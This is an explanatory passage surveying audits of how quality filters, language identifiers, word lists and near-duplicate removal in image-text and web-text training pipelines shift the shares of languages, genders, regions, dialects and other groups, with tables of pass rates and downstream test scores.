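Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the filter to a 12.8-million-pair version of the DataComp pool and recorded each group's pass rate, the percentage of its pairs that survived. They therefore compared the selection with its pool, which Kay and colleagues could not do for image search. A group's new share follows directly:

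$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{\text{group's pass rate}}{\text{overall pass rate}}.$$

They used software to identify the language of 100,000 captions. For gender, they ran Amazon's face analysis tool on 100,000 pictures and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The table combines their figures with this formula.

| Group | Share of the pool | Pass rate | Share after filtering |
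|---|---|---|---|
| Captions in English | 36% | 48% | 57% |
| Captions in other languages | 64% | 20% | 43% |
| Faces labelled female | 41% | 25% | 38% |
| Faces labelled male | 59% | 29% | 62% |

Filtering raises English from about a third of the pool to more than half of the selection, although nobody set a rule about language. The effect on gender is much smaller. Women's pass rate is 87% of men's, which would satisfy the 80% rule for hiring. A difference of only about 0.12 standard deviations between the averages of two bell curves would produce that ratio.

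Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce lost the most. It does not hold for every group. When they grouped faces by race, using a method based on CLIP's own representation of each face, the Asian cluster had the lowest pass rate, followed by White, Latino and Black. White faces ranked second lowest even though they made up two thirds of the pool. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but older women passed much less often than older men.

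The results for captions differ from those for faces. About 61% of the pairs whose text mentioned a woman passed, twice the overall rate, probably because such captions are in English and describe a person. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, because their owners write accurate captions to sell the pictures.

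The audit cannot establish the cause of that last result. Some groups may appear more often on sites with careful captions, in which case even an unbiased scorer would pass them more often. Hong and colleagues say they cannot separate this cause from bias in CLIP. The labels are also guesses by software, and the race clusters come from a CLIP model, so the model that selected the pictures also helped sort them into groups.

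### Text filters and the people behind the pages

Developers of language models filter text in much the same way. OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to tell trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and used its score to decide which pages to keep. Other pipelines apply written rules about length, repetition and symbols, or drop pages that a language identifier does not recognise as English.

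Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten such filters on 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used the about page to identify who ran the site, where, and on what subject, and scored another page chosen at random from the same site. Since developers use different cut-offs, they simulated both keeping only the top 10% of pages and removing the bottom 10%.

A filter that keeps the top 10% of pages would keep 10% on each topic if it ignored subject matter. Three of the classifiers, all trained partly on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia as examples of high quality, kept 27% to 32% of pages from news and media sites. A GPT-3-style classifier set to remove the bottom 10% of pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Such classifiers score a page by how closely it resembles their high-quality examples, few of which are about inspecting houses. Pages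 by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the relationship was small.

Geography mattered most for the language identifiers. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser check for English. Some pages had the same text in English and Chinese, and the identifiers sometimes mistook names of people, places or products for foreign text. Subject matter also explained part of the gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into one low-scoring topic about industrial equipment. When Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from every language identifier.

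Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favour the polished prose of organisations, but nearly all of them favoured individuals, partly because company pages are shorter and more repetitive. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. An earlier study they cite found that GPT-3's classifier favoured high-school newspapers from wealthier, more urban areas, so wealth may affect scores within a country without explaining differences between countries.

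Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but a real pipeline applies several in a row, so the pass rates multiply. If three filters each passed one group at 87% of another group's rate, the first group's combined pass rate would be 66% of the other's.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer pipelines may instead ask a language model to rate each page against a written definition of quality (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026). *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested how 16 automated filters, including some of this kind, treat African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to web pages that a dialect classifier assigned to this variety than to pages it assigned to the English of White Americans.

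The pages were also shorter, averaging about 510 in length compared with 785. Lucy and colleagues found that most filters give longer pages higher scores, so length may explain some of the gap. The dialect labels are weak too. Three native speakers checked a sample of pages from C4, a web corpus that Google built to train language models. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the pages that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect. Many of the others were lists of rappers' names and search terms.

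C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without one of its filters, a list of banned words. The list removed 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those labelled as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604). Some of this loss was desirable, since the native speakers judged pages from the unfiltered version inappropriate or stereotyped more often than pages from the filtered one. But they also judged 29% of the remaining pages inappropriate for a model to imitate, so the list missed much of what it was meant to catch.

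Corpora with stricter quality filters had smaller shares of documents with the label. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb, a large public corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter even more than the filters, because everyday speech in this variety seldom appears on web pages.

Whether a filter removes a larger share of mentions of women or of men depends on the kind of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) sampled an August 2024 crawl and found about 128,000 mentions per sample of people listed in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Women accounted for 21.5% of these mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

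| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| List of sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

The quality filter trained on Reddit links would raise women's share of the mentions to 24.7%, while the word list would lower it to 21.2%. Comparing only the relative rates would hide how much more text the quality filter affects. These figures cover people famous enough to be in Wikidata and may not hold for women in general.

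A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four harmful-content filters on sentences from the same crawl and found wide gaps between groups. One filter, a list of sexual terms, flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61% for women and 47% for men. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they are not removal rates. The same list flagged 99% of mentions of Central Americans, which is high enough that one kind of page, such as adult advertising, may dominate that sample. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

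It is unclear how much a developer gains by discarding more text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality classifiers help because they discard the worst text, and that the pages they keep do not especially resemble the high-quality examples used to train them. The paper also reports that the scores reflect unrelated features, such as length. The best percentage to keep depends on how much computing power is available. If most of the benefit comes from removing the worst pages, a mild cut could achieve it while changing group shares less than a severe one, though the paper does not measure group shares.

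### Removing near-duplicates

The web contains many identical or nearly identical pictures, such as photographs of one product from several angles. Removing the extras saves computation. SemDeDup (2023) can discard half of LAION-400M, and models trained on the rest do nearly as well on standard tests. It first uses CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Comparing every pair of pictures would take about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons, so the method sorts the pictures into 50,000 clusters and compares them only within each cluster. When pictures are more alike than a set threshold, it keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre and discards the others.

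Removing near-duplicates can change group shares in two ways. First, one group's pictures may repeat more often than another's. Suppose a pool has 60 pictures of men in 30 sets of two near-copies, and 40 pictures of women in ten sets of four. Keeping one picture from each set leaves 30 pictures of men and 10 of women, so women's share falls from 40% to 25%. If the women's pictures repeated less often than the men's, their share would rise. Second, a set may include more than one group. Ten similar photographs of doctors at a desk may show seven men and three women, and the rule for choosing which picture to keep then determines whether it shows a man or a woman.

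Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, change only that rule. A developer writes down the groups to protect, and Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. CLIP turns short captions such as "a photo of" each group into lists of numbers, and the average for each group serves as its prototype. Within each cluster, the algorithm then works as follows:

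1. Pick an unvisited picture at random and collect its near-copies.
2. Look at the pictures kept so far and find the prototype that they resemble least on average.
3. Keep the near-copy most similar to that prototype, and discard the others.
4. Update the averages and repeat until no picture is left.

For the first set of near-copies in a cluster, the algorithm keeps the picture with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes. For each later set, it keeps the picture most similar to the prototype that the kept pictures match least on average. Suppose the pictures kept so far from a cluster of medical staff have an average similarity of 0.26 to the prototype for young White men and 0.19 to the one for older Black women, the lowest average for any prototype. If the next set has three near-copies with similarities of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24 to the second prototype, the algorithm keeps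 the one at 0.24. The selection took about an hour on a machine with 32 processors.

The algorithm sets no minimum for any group and does not count group members, so it guarantees no group a particular share. It can choose only among near-copies and treats each cluster separately, which prevents it from making up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses. But it also cannot balance male and female dancers if the clustering separates them. It also relies on how CLIP represents each group.

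In a test on about 50,000 labelled pictures of people, SemDeDup reduced the share of people not labelled masculine from 32.9% to 31.9%, while FairDeDup reduced it only to 32.3%. The share outside the majority skin-tone category fell from 51.3% to 50.5% with SemDeDup and to 51.1% with FairDeDup. The shifts were consistent over ten runs but small.

Slyman and colleagues also trained a CLIP-style model on each version of LAION-400M. They measured how often each model recognised people in 52 roles, mostly occupations, and compared the rates between groups. The gaps below are in percentage points.

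| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct label in top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender gap, average role | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, worst role | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone gap, average role | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone gap, worst role | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and young, average role | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and old, worst role | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

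FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure of gender and skin tone, but worse on the average gap between middle-aged and young people. In a separate search test, its results were also more skewed by age than those of the model trained on all the data. The differences between averages are about one point, and the paper reports one model per dataset, so some of them may be due to chance. All three models made 16 passes through their data, so the two trained on reduced data took half as many steps, which could also have affected the gaps.

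### Which test scores rise and which fall

SemDeDup lowered the ImageNet score by 0.2 points, while the worst gender gap grew by more than four points. Filters are usually defended with scores like the ImageNet one. DataComp's organisers judged filters by tests such as ImageNet, and Deas and colleagues note that developers of language models judge their filters by general tests such as MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. Critics rely on scores for particular groups or regions, and most of the audits above measure only who is in the data.

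*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compares both kinds of score for SigLIP models trained on 10 billion examples each. Some models were trained only on examples with English captions, as in much earlier work. Others were trained on examples with captions from all languages, machine-translated into English, so the training data differed in its coverage of the world but not in its language. Each figure is an average of three models.

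| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Household objects from 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Common objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% |

The English-only model scored higher on the tests that developers usually report, and lower on all three tests that cover more of the world. Most ImageNet pictures come from a few Western countries, so an English filter selects training data that resembles ImageNet. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 points with English captions and 27.4 with all captions. The English-only model also mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

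Developers can combine the two datasets. Training on an even mixture gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, which keeps most of the gain on landmarks and loses less than one point on ImageNet. Training on the translated data first and on English for the last sixth of training matched the English-only model on ImageNet, but reached only 45.9% on landmarks. As with representation bias in the M4 experiments, the data that came last had a large influence.

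Pouget and colleagues repeated the language comparison after a quality filter had removed about 60% of the pairs. The filter used a scoring model trained on captions from around the world. The English-only model still led by 0.6 points on ImageNet, but trailed by 2.2 on Dollar Street and 2.5 on landmarks, with no real difference on GeoDE. These runs used a billion pairs, and there was no unfiltered run of the same size, so the results don't show the effect of the quality filter.

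Regions that start with little data have the most to lose from filtering. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average, with no sign of improvement. It also cites tests in which language models made more errors on facts about poorer countries, and links these errors to the shortage of data.

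Better scoring models may remove part of the problem. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones performed as well as classifiers built for each language, without an English-centred bias. But scores shifted for languages the classifier had not seen in training, so a single cut-off would remove a larger share of some languages than of others, even if the classifier ranked pages correctly within each language. Taking the top 30% of each language separately would avoid this, and would have kept English at 36% in the pool Hong and colleagues studied. This requires one cut-off per language, just as group limits in a linear program lead to one cut-off per group.

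### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see what developers say about filtering out harmful content. The reports for ten of the model families they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention it. Others covered it in a sentence or two. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" without naming them. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open since the first wave of models with full documentation.

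The survey, which covers reports up to about the end of 2024, found little work on whether filters reduce the share of vulnerable groups. It names one exception, the Allen Institute for AI's public corpus Dolma, whose creators tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Google reported the share of English pages in the SigLIP 2 data, but that figure doesn't cover the people in the pictures.

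Outsiders can therefore audit public collections such as LAION, C4 and DataComp, but not the data behind most commercial models. They also cannot audit the training data for CLIP, the model that does the scoring, because OpenAI has not released those data or fully described how it filtered them. Hong and colleagues suspect that CLIP gives high scores to pairs that resemble its own training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.
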